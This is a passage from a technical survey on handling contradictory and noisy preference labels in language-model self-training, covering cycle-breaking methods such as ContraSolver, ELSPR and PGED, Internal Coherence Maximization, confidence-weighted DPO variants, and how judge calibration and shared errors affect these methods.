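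With four answers, the scale of the weights begins to matter. Suppose A beats B with a confidence of 0.99, B beats both C and D with 0.9, and both C and D beat A with 0.8. C and D are so similar that the cut-off has removed the edge between them. There are three main ways to break the cycles:

| Labels overruled | Ranking | Sum of log-odds | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, then C and D, then A | 4.60 | 0.99 |
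| C over A and D over A | A, B, then C and D | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| B over C and B over D | C and D, then A, B | 4.39 | 1.80 |

Suppose a contradiction can be resolved by overruling either one label at 0.99 or two labels at 0.8. Minimizing the sum of the overruled probabilities discards the 0.99 label, the judge's most confident. Minimizing the sum of log-odds keeps it, and the resulting ranking is about six times as probable as the alternative. The methods differ because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a label at 0.99 gets only 1.24 times the weight of one at 0.8. But a judge who is right 99 times in 100 makes a twentieth as many mistakes as one who is right 80 times in 100. Log-odds reflect this by giving the 0.99 label 3.3 times the weight.

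Ranked pairs also keeps the 0.99 label in this example, but it disagrees with the most probable ranking once there are enough answers like C and D. If four such answers each lose to B at 0.9 and beat A at 0.8, the penalty for overruling their wins over A is 4 × 1.39 = 5.55, more than the 4.60 for overruling A over B. The most probable ranking then puts B first, while ranked pairs still puts A first and would do so even with forty such answers.

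Which rule is better here depends on how independent the labels' errors are. Four independent labels at 80% are stronger evidence than one label at 99%, and ranked pairs doesn't account for this. But if the four answers are near-copies, a judge that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about all four, so the four labels together should get hardly more weight than one. Adding up their log-odds would then count the same evidence four times. In a self-training loop, all the answers come from one model and all the labels from one judge, so the errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Ranked pairs also depends only on the order of the confidence values, while the sum of log-odds depends on their size.

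Computing time is a weak argument against the most probable ranking when there are few answers to rank. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* points out that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of answers grows. But ten answers have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all.

### What ContraSolver achieved

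Zhang and colleagues tested ContraSolver in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, two small models that were already a year old. They ran one round of self-training and compared ContraSolver with two simpler methods, which selected the same number of pairs either at random or by highest confidence. Both simpler methods still used the model's own labels.

Three of the test sets consist of requests for harmful content, and the score is the share of replies that string matching classifies as safe. In the sentiment test, the model continues a film review, and the score is the share of positive continuations.

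| Model and test | Before training | Random pairs | Most confident pairs | ContraSolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, SafeEdit | 56.67% | 56.22% | 62.96% | 68.37% |
| Llama-2, AdvBench | 65.77% | 71.92% | 85.96% | 90.00% |
| Llama-2, MaliciousInstruct | 62.00% | 70.00% | 83.00% | 84.00% |
| Llama-2, sentiment | 52.7% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 87.2% |
| Vicuna, SafeEdit | 13.78% | 21.78% | 14.42% | 26.74% |
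| Vicuna, AdvBench | 7.89% | 21.15% | 21.35% | 21.73% |
| Vicuna, MaliciousInstruct | 7.00% | 20.00% | 13.00% | 21.00% |
| Vicuna, sentiment | 60.2% | 65.1% | 66.5% | 72.1% |

ContraSolver has the highest score in every row, but its lead over the best alternative ranges from less than half a point to nearly seven points. Random pairs often account for much of the improvement. On the sentiment test, they raised Llama-2's score by 27 points, and ContraSolver added another 8. Human evaluators checked replies to 100 AdvBench prompts and found 91% harmless with ContraSolver and 86% with the most confident pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

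Selecting pairs by confidence worked poorly for Vicuna. On SafeEdit, training on its most confident pairs gave 14.42%, barely better than no training and well below the 21.78% for random pairs. The same thing happened on MaliciousInstruct. Vicuna's confidence may have been a poor guide to which reply was safer. Or the labels may have been right but taught the model little, because the most confident pairs tend to be those with an obvious winner. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since nobody checked the labels.

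That gap also affects how to interpret ContraSolver's success. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the overruled preferences with human verdicts, so there is no evidence of how often the algorithm overruled a preference that humans would have shared. They acknowledge that their key assumption, that preferences with higher confidence are more reliable, "has not been scientifically validated". ContraSolver's advantage could also come from training only on prompts where the model's preferences contradict each other, since these may be the most useful for training. The paper reports no baseline trained on random pairs from the same prompts, which would have tested this.

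After training, the models contradicted themselves less often. The share of SafeEdit prompts with a cycle fell from 13.3% to 10.4% for Llama-2 and from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna, and it also fell on the other three tasks. However, the team measured this on the training prompts, using the same answers that the training pairs came from. Even there, most of the contradictions remained. For Llama-2, the share of prompts with a cycle was still 78% to 89% of its earlier level across the four tasks.

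One reason may be that DPO trains the model to write the preferred answers, whereas the cycles appear in its judgments. Zhang and colleagues also don't report such figures for the models trained on random or high-confidence pairs, so the decline might come from self-training in general rather than from resolving contradictions.

### Resolving cycles without confidence

Other methods break cycles by counting wins. ELSPR, by Yu and colleagues, looks for groups of answers in which every answer can reach every other along the edges. Every cycle lies inside such a group. Within each group, ELSPR ranks the answers by how many comparisons they won, treats equal counts as ties, and removes every label that disagrees with this ranking.

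This can lead to different decisions. In the triangle with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, each answer has one win, so ELSPR treats all three as tied and drops all three labels. In the four-answer example, B beats both C and D while A beats only B, so ELSPR ranks B above A and drops the label preferring A to B, which has 99% confidence.

Yu and colleagues used ELSPR to clean training data for a judge, not in a self-training loop. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 language models, and the team fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on either all of the larger model's verdicts or the roughly 80% that remained after cleaning. They tested the resulting judges on answers from seven other models. Cleaning reduced the average share of answers involved in non-transitive preferences from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement came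 from which labels were removed. But the judge became hardly more accurate. Its agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, as one would expect if most of its errors never form cycles.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PGED, which pools the verdicts of several judges. The weight of an edge from one answer to another is the number of times the judges preferred the first. PGED aims to eliminate all cycles by removing edges with the smallest possible total weight. This resembles the Kemeny criterion, with votes in place of log-odds. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so PGED uses a shortcut. Among the answers not yet ranked, it repeatedly places those that nothing beats next from the top and those that beat nothing next from the bottom. When there are none of either, it places the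 answer whose outgoing weight most exceeds its incoming weight next from the top.

The team's main test was to pick the best of ten answers that Qwen2-72B had written to each question. Three of the five benchmarks consist of programming or mathematics problems whose answers can be right or wrong independently of any judge's taste. The averages over all five were:

| Method | Judge | Average score |
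|---|---|---|
| Verdicts as they are | Qwen2-72B | 53.07 |
| ContraSolver | Qwen2-72B | 54.11 |
| PGED's cycle removal only | Qwen2-72B | 55.02 |
| Majority vote | Three models of 7–8B parameters | 53.73 |
| Pooled graph, cycles left in | Same three | 54.87 |
| PGED | Same three | 56.98 |

Removing cycles improved selection for all four single judges on all five benchmarks. This is better evidence for resolving contradictions than Gupta and Kumar's small test on rankings of summarization systems, which found no consistent benefit. But some of the improvements were tiny, such as 0.08 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

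The results do not support using confidence. With the same judge, PGED's cycle removal did slightly better than ContraSolver without using any confidence values. About three quarters of the difference comes from one benchmark, HumanEval, so this does not show that win counts are superior. Still, if confidence were a strong guide to which label in a cycle is wrong, ContraSolver should have had a clear advantage.

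Hu and colleagues also tested the methods for choosing training data. Qwen1.5-14B generated eight responses to each of 5,000 instructions, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the responses each method ranked highest. Their baseline was the longest response to each instruction. Averaged over four benchmarks, the win rate against the original model was 58.2% for PGED, 56.1% for ContraSolver and 56.0% for the longest-response baseline. The baseline did better than ContraSolver on two of the four. Either ContraSolver's judge mostly preferred longer responses, or the evaluation rewarded length and hid any difference in quality.

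Pooling should help if the judges make different mistakes, and a theorem in the same paper makes this precise. Suppose each judge independently reverses each true preference with a probability below 0.5. As the number of judges grows, the probability that the pooled and cleaned graph contains all the true preferences approaches 1. But the guarantee is weak for small panels. If ten answers have a strict order and each judge gets 20% of pairs wrong, the theorem's formula requires 167 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success, and it guarantees nothing with three. Real performance can exceed this bound, and the experiments suggest that it does. The assumption of independence is a greater obstacle for self-training, because Hu and colleagues drew their judges from three different model families, which a self-training loop cannot do.

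### Judging all the labels together

All these methods treat a label's strength as fixed before the search for contradictions begins. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, lets it depend on the other labels. For comparisons, each item is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which the model has to label true or false. The quality of a complete set of labels is

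U = α · Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − (number of inconsistencies)

To obtain the probabilities, the team shows a pretrained model the other labelled claims as examples and asks for the missing label. The sum is high when each label is predictable from the rest because they all appear to follow a single principle that the model recognizes. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

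ICM cannot try every possible set of labels for thousands of claims, so it searches step by step. It starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and fixes any resulting inconsistency. It keeps the new label if U rises. It may also keep the label if U falls, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run. ICM can pick the same claim more than once, so it can correct early mistakes.

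For comparisons, ICM counts labels as inconsistent only when both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are marked true. It does not penalize longer cycles, which could not arise in Wen and colleagues' preference data because each prompt, taken from the Alpaca dataset, had only two answers. ICM is therefore not a direct competitor to ContraSolver, but it offers a different account of when to trust a label, since a model that would give a label with 60% confidence in isolation can become nearly certain of it when it sees a hundred other labels.

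On Alpaca, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on ICM's labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 68.0% of test pairs. The figure was 65.5% when the training labels came from individual human annotators and 65.2% when they came from GPT-4o. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a chat assistant with the resulting reward model. A separate, production-grade reward model rated this assistant, on average, as highly as one trained with human labels. It rated the ICM-based assistant higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

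Wen and colleagues' additional tests help to show that this success comes mostly from mutual predictability, or how well the labels predict one another, while consistency rules out useless solutions. An older method called CCS, which searches a model's internal activations for a signal that satisfies logical consistency but doesn't measure mutual predictability, reached only 53.0% on Alpaca, close to guessing. But when the team removed the consistency term from ICM, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label for every claim, because identical labels are the easiest to predict from one another.

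Wen and colleagues also gave the same models examples with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors in random places. The models consistently performed worse than with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful a set of labels is for training, and a method that resolves contradictions can help without making many more labels correct.

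The same fit limits what ICM can find. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) puts ICM, debate between models and some other methods into one framework, in which each searches for the behaviour that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. Its central theorem is that this works when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the correct data. Wen and colleagues built a task that doesn't meet this condition, using pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun and defining that poem as the better one. Pretrained models judge poems by unrelated criteria, and ICM did no better than chance. If human preferences differ from the model's in a similar way, making its labels more coherent will not reveal the difference.

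## Using confidence as a weight in the training loss

The methods in the previous section settle each contradiction before training begins. Another approach leaves the conflicting labels in the data and uses confidence to set how strongly each label affects the model. Training then balances the labels against each other, without a separate algorithm to look for cycles.

### Filtering, weighting and softening

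There are three ways to use confidence in training. Filtering drops every pair whose confidence is below a cut-off. Weighting keeps the pair but multiplies its loss by a number w, so filtering is the special case in which every w is 0 or 1. Softening instead changes the label, for example from "A is better" to "A is better with probability 0.8".

Let m be the margin of a pair, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer. The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(m). Its slope with respect to m shows how hard training pushes on the margin, and when the slope is negative, training pushes the margin up.

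| | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by w | −w log σ(m) | −w σ(−m) |
| Softened to q | −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m) | σ(m) − q |

Suppose no other pair affects this one. The weighted slope is negative at every margin, so training raises the margin without limit, and w only changes the speed. The softened slope reaches zero when σ(m) = q, or m = log(q/(1 − q)). A soft label of 0.6 therefore stops the margin at 0.41, and one of 0.9 stops it at 2.20.

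Early in training, soft labels and weights can be indistinguishable. DPO usually starts with the model equal to its reference, so the margin m is 0, and a soft label of q and a weight of 2q − 1 give the same slope, −(q − ½). The slopes diverge as the margin grows. With q = 0.6, the softened pair's slope reaches zero at a margin of 0.41, where the weighted pair still has 80% of its initial slope.

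Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive a more general rule. Suppose a pair has many labels, a share q of them favour A, and these labels have weight g⁺ while the rest have weight g⁻. The best margin is

log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g⁺/g⁻)

When two labels disagree, only the ratio of their weights affects the final margin, so doubling both weights doesn't change it. A soft label is equivalent to one label on each side, with weights q and 1 − q. So a weight can change the final margin only if something pushes the margin in the opposite direction.

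### Weights inside a cycle

In a cycle, the other labels do push the scores in the opposite direction. In the triangle from the previous section, A beats B with a confidence of 0.9, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.6. If we fit Bradley-Terry scores to these labels, the margins around the cycle must add up to zero. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows that w·σ(−m) is the same for every label at the best fit. With the confidences as weights, this gives margins of about 0.35, 0.14 and −0.49. The third margin is negative, so the fitted scores rank A above C, contrary to the label.

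The other uses of confidence give the same ranking but different degrees of certainty:

| Use of confidence | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weights equal to confidence: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 59% | 53% | 62% |
| Weights of 2p − 1: 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 78% | 70% | 89% |
| Soft labels: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 63% | 53% | 67% |
| Weakest label dropped | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 100% |

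Changing the weights from p to 2p − 1 raises the preference for A over C from 62% to 89%, although the judge favored C over A with 60% confidence. The choice of weight function therefore matters substantially, even when every function ranks the labels identically. For comparison, the calculation in the previous section, which assumed independent errors and a strict true order, gave 84%, 66% and 70%.

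Weighting can also reverse more than one label in a triangle. If A beats B with confidence 0.99 and the other two labels have confidence 0.6 each, both the weighted fit and the soft-label fit place C halfway between A and B. This reverses both weaker labels, whereas ContraSolver would reverse only one of them.

### Weights that fade during training

Large networks can often fit every label in the training data. A network that can do this behaves like the isolated pair above, with every margin growing and the weights affecting only the speed. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported in 2019 that weights on training examples affect what a deep network learns early on, but that the effect shrinks as training continues. L2 regularization and batch normalization restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

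In 2021, Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues argued that the weights lose their effect because of the logistic loss, whose slope shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, and not because of the size of the network. The weights kept their effect with losses whose slope shrinks more slowly.

This problem doesn't affect labels in a cycle, because no set of scores can satisfy them all, however large the network is. The margins stay finite and continue to depend on the weights. The fading matters for wrong labels that contradict no other label, such as a wrong label on the single pair per prompt in Yuan and colleagues' loop. A low weight on such a pair delays the mistake, but with enough training the model may still learn it. Training for less time gives some protection. Kim and colleagues make one pass over the data in each round, while Afzali and colleagues make five, and neither team reports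 how the benefit of confidence changes with the number of passes.

### One error rate for all labels

The simplest corrections for wrong labels assume that annotators reverse labels at random at some rate ε, and do not need a confidence for each pair. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that with these reversals, if the true probability that A is better is P, a model trained with ordinary DPO settles at P + (1 − 2P)ε. With P = 90% and ε = 20%, it settles at 74%.

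Two methods respond to this in opposite ways. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives every label the soft label 1 − ε. In the example, this moves the model further towards 50%, from 74% to 64%. Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines the loss for the observed label with the loss for its reverse:

[(1 − ε) · loss(label) − ε · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

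Averaged over the random reversals, the rDPO loss equals the loss on the true label, so the model returns to 90%. But rDPO needs the right ε. It also pushes the margin up harder than DPO on an isolated label, because it subtracts the loss on the reversed label, which would limit the margin if it were added.

cDPO has done badly in experiments with artificially reversed labels. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, after reversing 40% of its labels. The trained model's win rate against the older model text-davinci-003 was 82.67% with DPO, 83.23% with rDPO and 58.88% with cDPO. Qu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with 20% to 40% of the labels reversed, and had GPT-5.1 evaluate the results. cDPO lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won in all six settings, while rDPO won more often than it lost.

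These results are weak evidence about soft labels in self-training, because self-generated labels arise differently. If 60% of people prefer A, about 40% of human labels will favour B, and DPO trained on many such pairs learns a preference for A of about 60%, even with hard labels. A model that leans 60% towards A labels every such pair "A". Training on those hard labels pushes its preference above 60%, and a soft label of 0.6 counteracts this.

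ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, chooses the weights during training by minimizing the weighted loss over both the model and the weights, with the sum of the weights fixed in advance. Shifting weight from a pair with a high loss to one with a lower loss always reduces the total, so the best weights are all 0 or 1. ROPO therefore drops the pairs with the highest losses, usually 20% of all pairs.

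ROPO's loss also differs from DPO's on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. DPO pushes hardest on these pairs, while ROPO's loss reduces the push to about a quarter of its maximum. On a summarization dataset, 60% of the pairs in the top fifth by ROPO loss had reversed labels, compared with about 34% in the top fifth by DPO loss.

Liang and colleagues' new loss appears to help more than their filter, although they call the filter the most effective part of their method. In their test with 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.67% to 86.34%, and adding the filter raised it to 88.07%. The new loss also contributed more than the filter when 20% of the labels were reversed.

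Qu and colleagues tested something closer to a confidence weight, multiplying each pair's loss by σ(m), the probability that the model in training currently assigns to the label. This beat ordinary DPO in all six settings. Their main method, in which a small network learns the weights, did clearly better than σ(m) weighting in some settings and about equally well in others. On summaries with 20% of the labels reversed, the learned weights averaged 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for reversed ones. On dialogue with 40% reversed, they hardly separated the two groups, averaging 0.52 and 0.50.

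A model's confidence can thus reveal random errors that someone else introduced into the labels. But in self-training, the model produces the labels itself, so its predictions initially match most of them, including the wrong ones.

### Confidence from a separate annotator

Afzali and colleagues avoid this by using two models in their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). A small annotator with 125 million or 500 million parameters learns from human labels on 30% of the pairs. It then labels the other 70%, and a student with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters trains on those labels. CW-PO weights each pair by 2(σ(d) − 0.5), where d is the gap between the annotator's two scores. If σ(d) is the probability p that the label is right, this weight equals the 2p − 1 from the table above, which is the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong.

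The main measure is the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model prefers the student's answer to the answer of the student's starting model. The averages below cover harmlessness data, helpfulness data and the two combined, all from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset:

| Training labels | OPT student, 1.3B | Qwen student, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Annotator's labels, equal weights | 66.7% | 60.8% |
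| Annotator's labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Annotator's labels, CW-PO weights | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Confidence seems to help a great deal here, and weighting does better than filtering. Afzali and colleagues add that the best cut-off for a filter differs between datasets, which makes it hard to choose in advance. But the baseline scores differ between two sets of results. On the combined data, the 7B student trained on human labels scored 61.8% in one set and 71.1% in the other, and the 1.3B student scored 64.4% and 71.5%. CW-PO scored 75.2% with the 7B student and 69.9% with the 1.3B student, so against the higher baselines its lead falls to 4.1 points for the 7B student, and it is 1.6 points behind for the 1.3B student.

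The paper mainly compares CW-PO with weak-LLM-supervised DPO, an earlier method that uses the annotator's labels without weights. CW-PO scores about five points higher on average, but it differs in both the weights and the annotator. The earlier method's annotator agreed with human labels on only 52% to 57% of pairs, compared with 63% to 69% for CW-PO's. The equal-weight rows in the table are a better test of the weights because they use the same annotator as CW-PO.

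The team also compared four weight functions with the 7B student. The average score was 72.7% for 2(σ(d) − 0.5) and 69.4% for σ(d), which gives a 50/50 label half as much weight as a certain one. Two versions based on the raw gap d, capped at 1, scored 68.4% and 70.1%. The difference between the two sigmoid functions fits the triangle example, where they gave very different results, but each score comes from a single training run. The paper's standard deviations describe variation between parts of the test set, not between runs.

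The annotator's labels work as well as human ones, which is surprising because about a third of them contradict the human labels. The annotator may average out the quirks of individual raters, or the reward model that scores the students may give higher scores to the same simple features that a small annotator learns. GPT-4 also preferred the CW-PO students, by an average of 4.7 points over the best alternative, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

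For the Qwen students, the advantage over human labels shrank with model size. On the combined data it was 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion, 4.1 at 7 billion and 1.8 at 14 billion. The OPT students showed no clear trend. Afzali and colleagues point out that stronger starting models leave less room for improvement on this measure.

Afzali and colleagues call their weight "a well-calibrated confidence score". The formula guarantees only that it lies between 0 and 1. The appendices show how the weights are distributed on five datasets and give a few examples of high- and low-confidence disagreements with human labels. They don't show how often labels with a given weight are right, although the team had human labels for the same pairs. Even if σ(d) were perfectly calibrated, the weight would not be, since a label with an 80% chance of being right would get a weight of 0.6.

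CW-PO is not self-training, but one of the paper's experiments comes closer to it. A 3-billion-parameter student wrote new answers during training, and the fixed annotator labelled them with confidence weights. The student scored 55.1% on the combined dialogue data and 46.2% on summaries, compared with 61.3% and 56.6% when it trained on existing answers. A score below 50% means the reward model usually rated the trained student's answers lower than those from its starting point.

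The researchers attribute this to a shift in the data, since the annotator had never seen answers like the student's. The same setup reached 85.3% and 66.9% with a reward model of similar size from another source, so fresh answers alone were not the problem. The weights are meant to reduce the influence of unreliable labels, but training still failed when the labels were least reliable.

### Vote shares as weights

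For problems with a definite answer, a model can supply the weights without a separate annotator. In Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (Prasad et al., 2024), the model solves each problem several times. A solution with the most common final answer is preferred, and one with the least common answer is rejected. The pair's weight is the difference between the two answers' shares of the attempts. If the most common answer appears in 10 of 16 attempts and the least common in 1, the weight is (10 − 1)/16, or about 0.56. The method also skips problems whose most common answer appears in too few attempts.

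Vote counts rank the answers, so these labels can't form a cycle. Prasad and colleagues reported that the method performed nearly as well as training with the correct answers on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The method depends on correct answers being more common than any single wrong answer. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake receives a high weight.

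### Confidence from the model being trained

Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), a method by Kim and colleagues, takes both its labels and its confidence in them from the model being trained. The main experiments use a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

1. DPO trains the model on 2,000 seed pairs. Kim and colleagues describe the labels as human, but they come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored the answers.
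2. In each of three rounds, the current model writes two answers to each new prompt. The answer whose probability has risen more since before the seed training becomes the preferred one.
3. DPO trains on these pairs. After the first fifth of the round, SPA starts to compute the model's current confidence in each label and softens the least confident 10% from 1 to 0.9.
4. For this last step, SPA does not use the confidence of the model itself. It estimates what a model that had moved further in the same direction would predict.

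The softening is mild. It reduces the slope of the loss on each affected pair by 0.1, a fifth of the slope at a margin of zero, and leaves the other 90% of pairs unchanged.

The estimate in step 4 is meant to give a partly independent second opinion. For each token, SPA computes

(1 + λ) · (current model's logits) − λ · (reference model's logits)

where logits are the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. The constant λ falls from 1/2 in the first round to 1/8 in the third. Kim and colleagues justify this with earlier work on how the strength of the drift penalty affects a trained model.

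The second opinion is less independent than it looks. Writing out the probabilities, which the paper does not do, gives the extrapolated margin as

(1 + λ)m − β(N(A) − N(B))

Here A is the preferred answer, and N(A) is the sum, over A's tokens, of the corrections that make the extrapolated probabilities add up to one. Multiplying every margin by 1 + λ does not change which 10% are lowest, so only the N terms can change which pairs SPA softens. Each correction is zero or positive, and larger where training has changed the model's predictions more. Longer answers therefore tend to have a larger N, and the extrapolated model has relatively less confidence in labels that favour them. This could counteract a length bias, but it is not a new judgement of the answers.

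The results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures wins against GPT-4 on 805 instructions and also reports a version adjusted for answer length, and from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives scores out of 10:

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed pairs only | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Three rounds, no softening | 14.41% | 19.91% | 6.86 |
| With softening, ordinary confidence | 14.70% | 19.94% | 7.09 |
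| With softening, extrapolated confidence | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |

The win rates don't support Kim and colleagues' description of softening as a crucial factor. About nine tenths of the improvement after the seed stage came without softening. The full method added another 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of roughly 1.4 points for a win rate of 20% on 805 instructions. The choice of seed pairs made a larger difference. With three different random selections, the length-adjusted win rate after two rounds was 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%.

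The method of labelling mattered much more. Labelling with PairRM, a separate reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs, gave a final win rate of only 9.46%. Using a judge built from the same starting model to compare the answers gave 9.18%. In another test, the team started from the model after round one and varied only the labelling in the next round. Measuring how much each answer's probability had risen since before the seed training gave a win rate of 19.56%. Measuring the rise since the previous round gave 17.66%, and using the probability with no reference gave 12.35%.

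Part of the gain probably comes from longer answers. The average length rose from 901 characters before preference training to 1,802 after the seed stage and 2,749 after two rounds. In the third round, the ordinary win rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13%, while the length-adjusted rate fell from 16.23% to 15.39%. With Llama 3 8B, SPA improved the win rate over seed training by more than nine points but raised the length-adjusted rate by less than one.

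SPA could have used the model's confidence in each pair directly as its soft label, but the model would then either learn nothing about the pair or become more confident without new evidence, depending on the reference model. Suppose the model's implicit rewards, measured from its original reference, give A a 73% chance of being better, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1. If training used 73% as the soft label and kept that reference, the loss would already be at its minimum. SPA instead takes the latest model as the new reference in each round, which resets the margin to zero. Training towards 73% would then add a second margin of 1, and the model's confidence, measured from the original reference, would rise to 88%. CREAM's soft labels depend on the agreement between two versions of the model, so they at least draw on something other than the current model's own score.

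## What makes a confidence weight reliable

The methods in the last two sections assume that the judge's confidence is reliable. Whether it is depends on three properties. Calibration means that confidence matches how often the labels are right. Discrimination means that right labels get higher confidence than wrong ones. Independence means that one error does not make another more likely. For now, a label counts as right if it agrees with the true ranking.

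### Calibration, discrimination and independence

A judge is calibrated if, among the labels it gives with confidence p, a share p is right. A single label cannot show this, so researchers sort labels into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

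Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.80 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 20 | 17 | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 points.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right labels above wrong ones, and 1 means that every right label has higher confidence than every wrong one. The judge in the table has an AUROC of 0.64.

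A judge can be calibrated without discriminating. If it is right on 70% of pairs and reports 70% confidence every time, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a forecaster that always predicts the average. In a cycle, such a judge gives all three labels the same weight, so its confidence can't break the tie. A judge can also discriminate without being calibrated. If the confidences in the table were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, the AUROC would still be 0.64, but the ECE would rise to 30 points.

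Neither measure detects shared errors. Suppose a judge compares A with four near-copies of B and prefers A each time with 80% confidence. If it is right about all four copies in 80% of such cases and wrong about all four in the rest, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Treating the labels as four independent pieces of evidence that A is better gives 0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 99.6%, but the true probability is still 80%. Independent errors alone don't make the weights reliable, though. A judge that tosses a coin for each verdict and always reports 90% confidence makes independent errors, but is right only half the time.

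*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) scores judges' confidence separately on calibration and discrimination. A confidence measure based on the average over both answer orders did better than standard measures on calibration and on discrimination.

### What each method needs

| Method | Result survives | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | Any change that keeps the order of the confidences | Discrimination among conflicting labels |
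| Smallest sum of log-odds | Multiplying all log-odds by the same number | Correct ratios between log-odds, independent errors |
| Loss weights | Multiplying all weights by the same number | Correct ratios between weights |
| Soft labels | Multiplying all log-odds by the same number, but only if one set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them all | Calibrated probabilities |

Ranked pairs uses confidence only to sort the labels, so uniform overconfidence does no harm. ContraSolver's cut-off at 0.51 is an exception, because when a judge inflates every confidence, more of its near-ties pass the cut-off.

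When a method picks the ranking with the smallest sum of overruled log-odds, the sizes of the confidences matter as well as their order. Doubling every label's log-odds doubles every ranking's total, so the same ranking still has the smallest. But uneven overconfidence can change the result. In the four-answer example from the section on ranked pairs, overruling A over B at 0.99 added 4.60 to the total, and overruling two labels at 0.8 added 2.77. Suppose the judge inflates 0.8 to 0.95 and 0.9 to 0.97 but leaves 0.99 alone. The confidences keep their order, but overruling the two weakest labels now adds 5.89, so the method discards the 0.99 label instead.

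Adding log-odds also requires independent errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) considers several judges who vote on the same pair. If their errors are independent given the truth, and both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the best decision is a vote weighted by the log-odds of each judge's accuracy, p. The chance of a wrong decision is then at most half the product of √(1 − (2p − 1)²) over the judges. This factor is 0.8 for a judge who is right 80% of the time, so the vote of ten such judges is wrong at most 5.4% of the time.

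Real judges fall well short of this. Li pooled 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers. Weighting votes by log-odds gave the right answer on 73.9% of pairs, compared with 70.4% for a simple majority. But the combined probabilities had an average log loss of 1.23, worse than the 0.69 from reporting 50% for every pair. The ECE was 26 points, about the gap between 73.9% and 100%, so the pooled vote must have given its chosen answer a probability near 100% on nearly every pair. Shared errors are the likely cause of this overconfidence, since the 38 judges came from only nine model families, and a self-training loop has only one.

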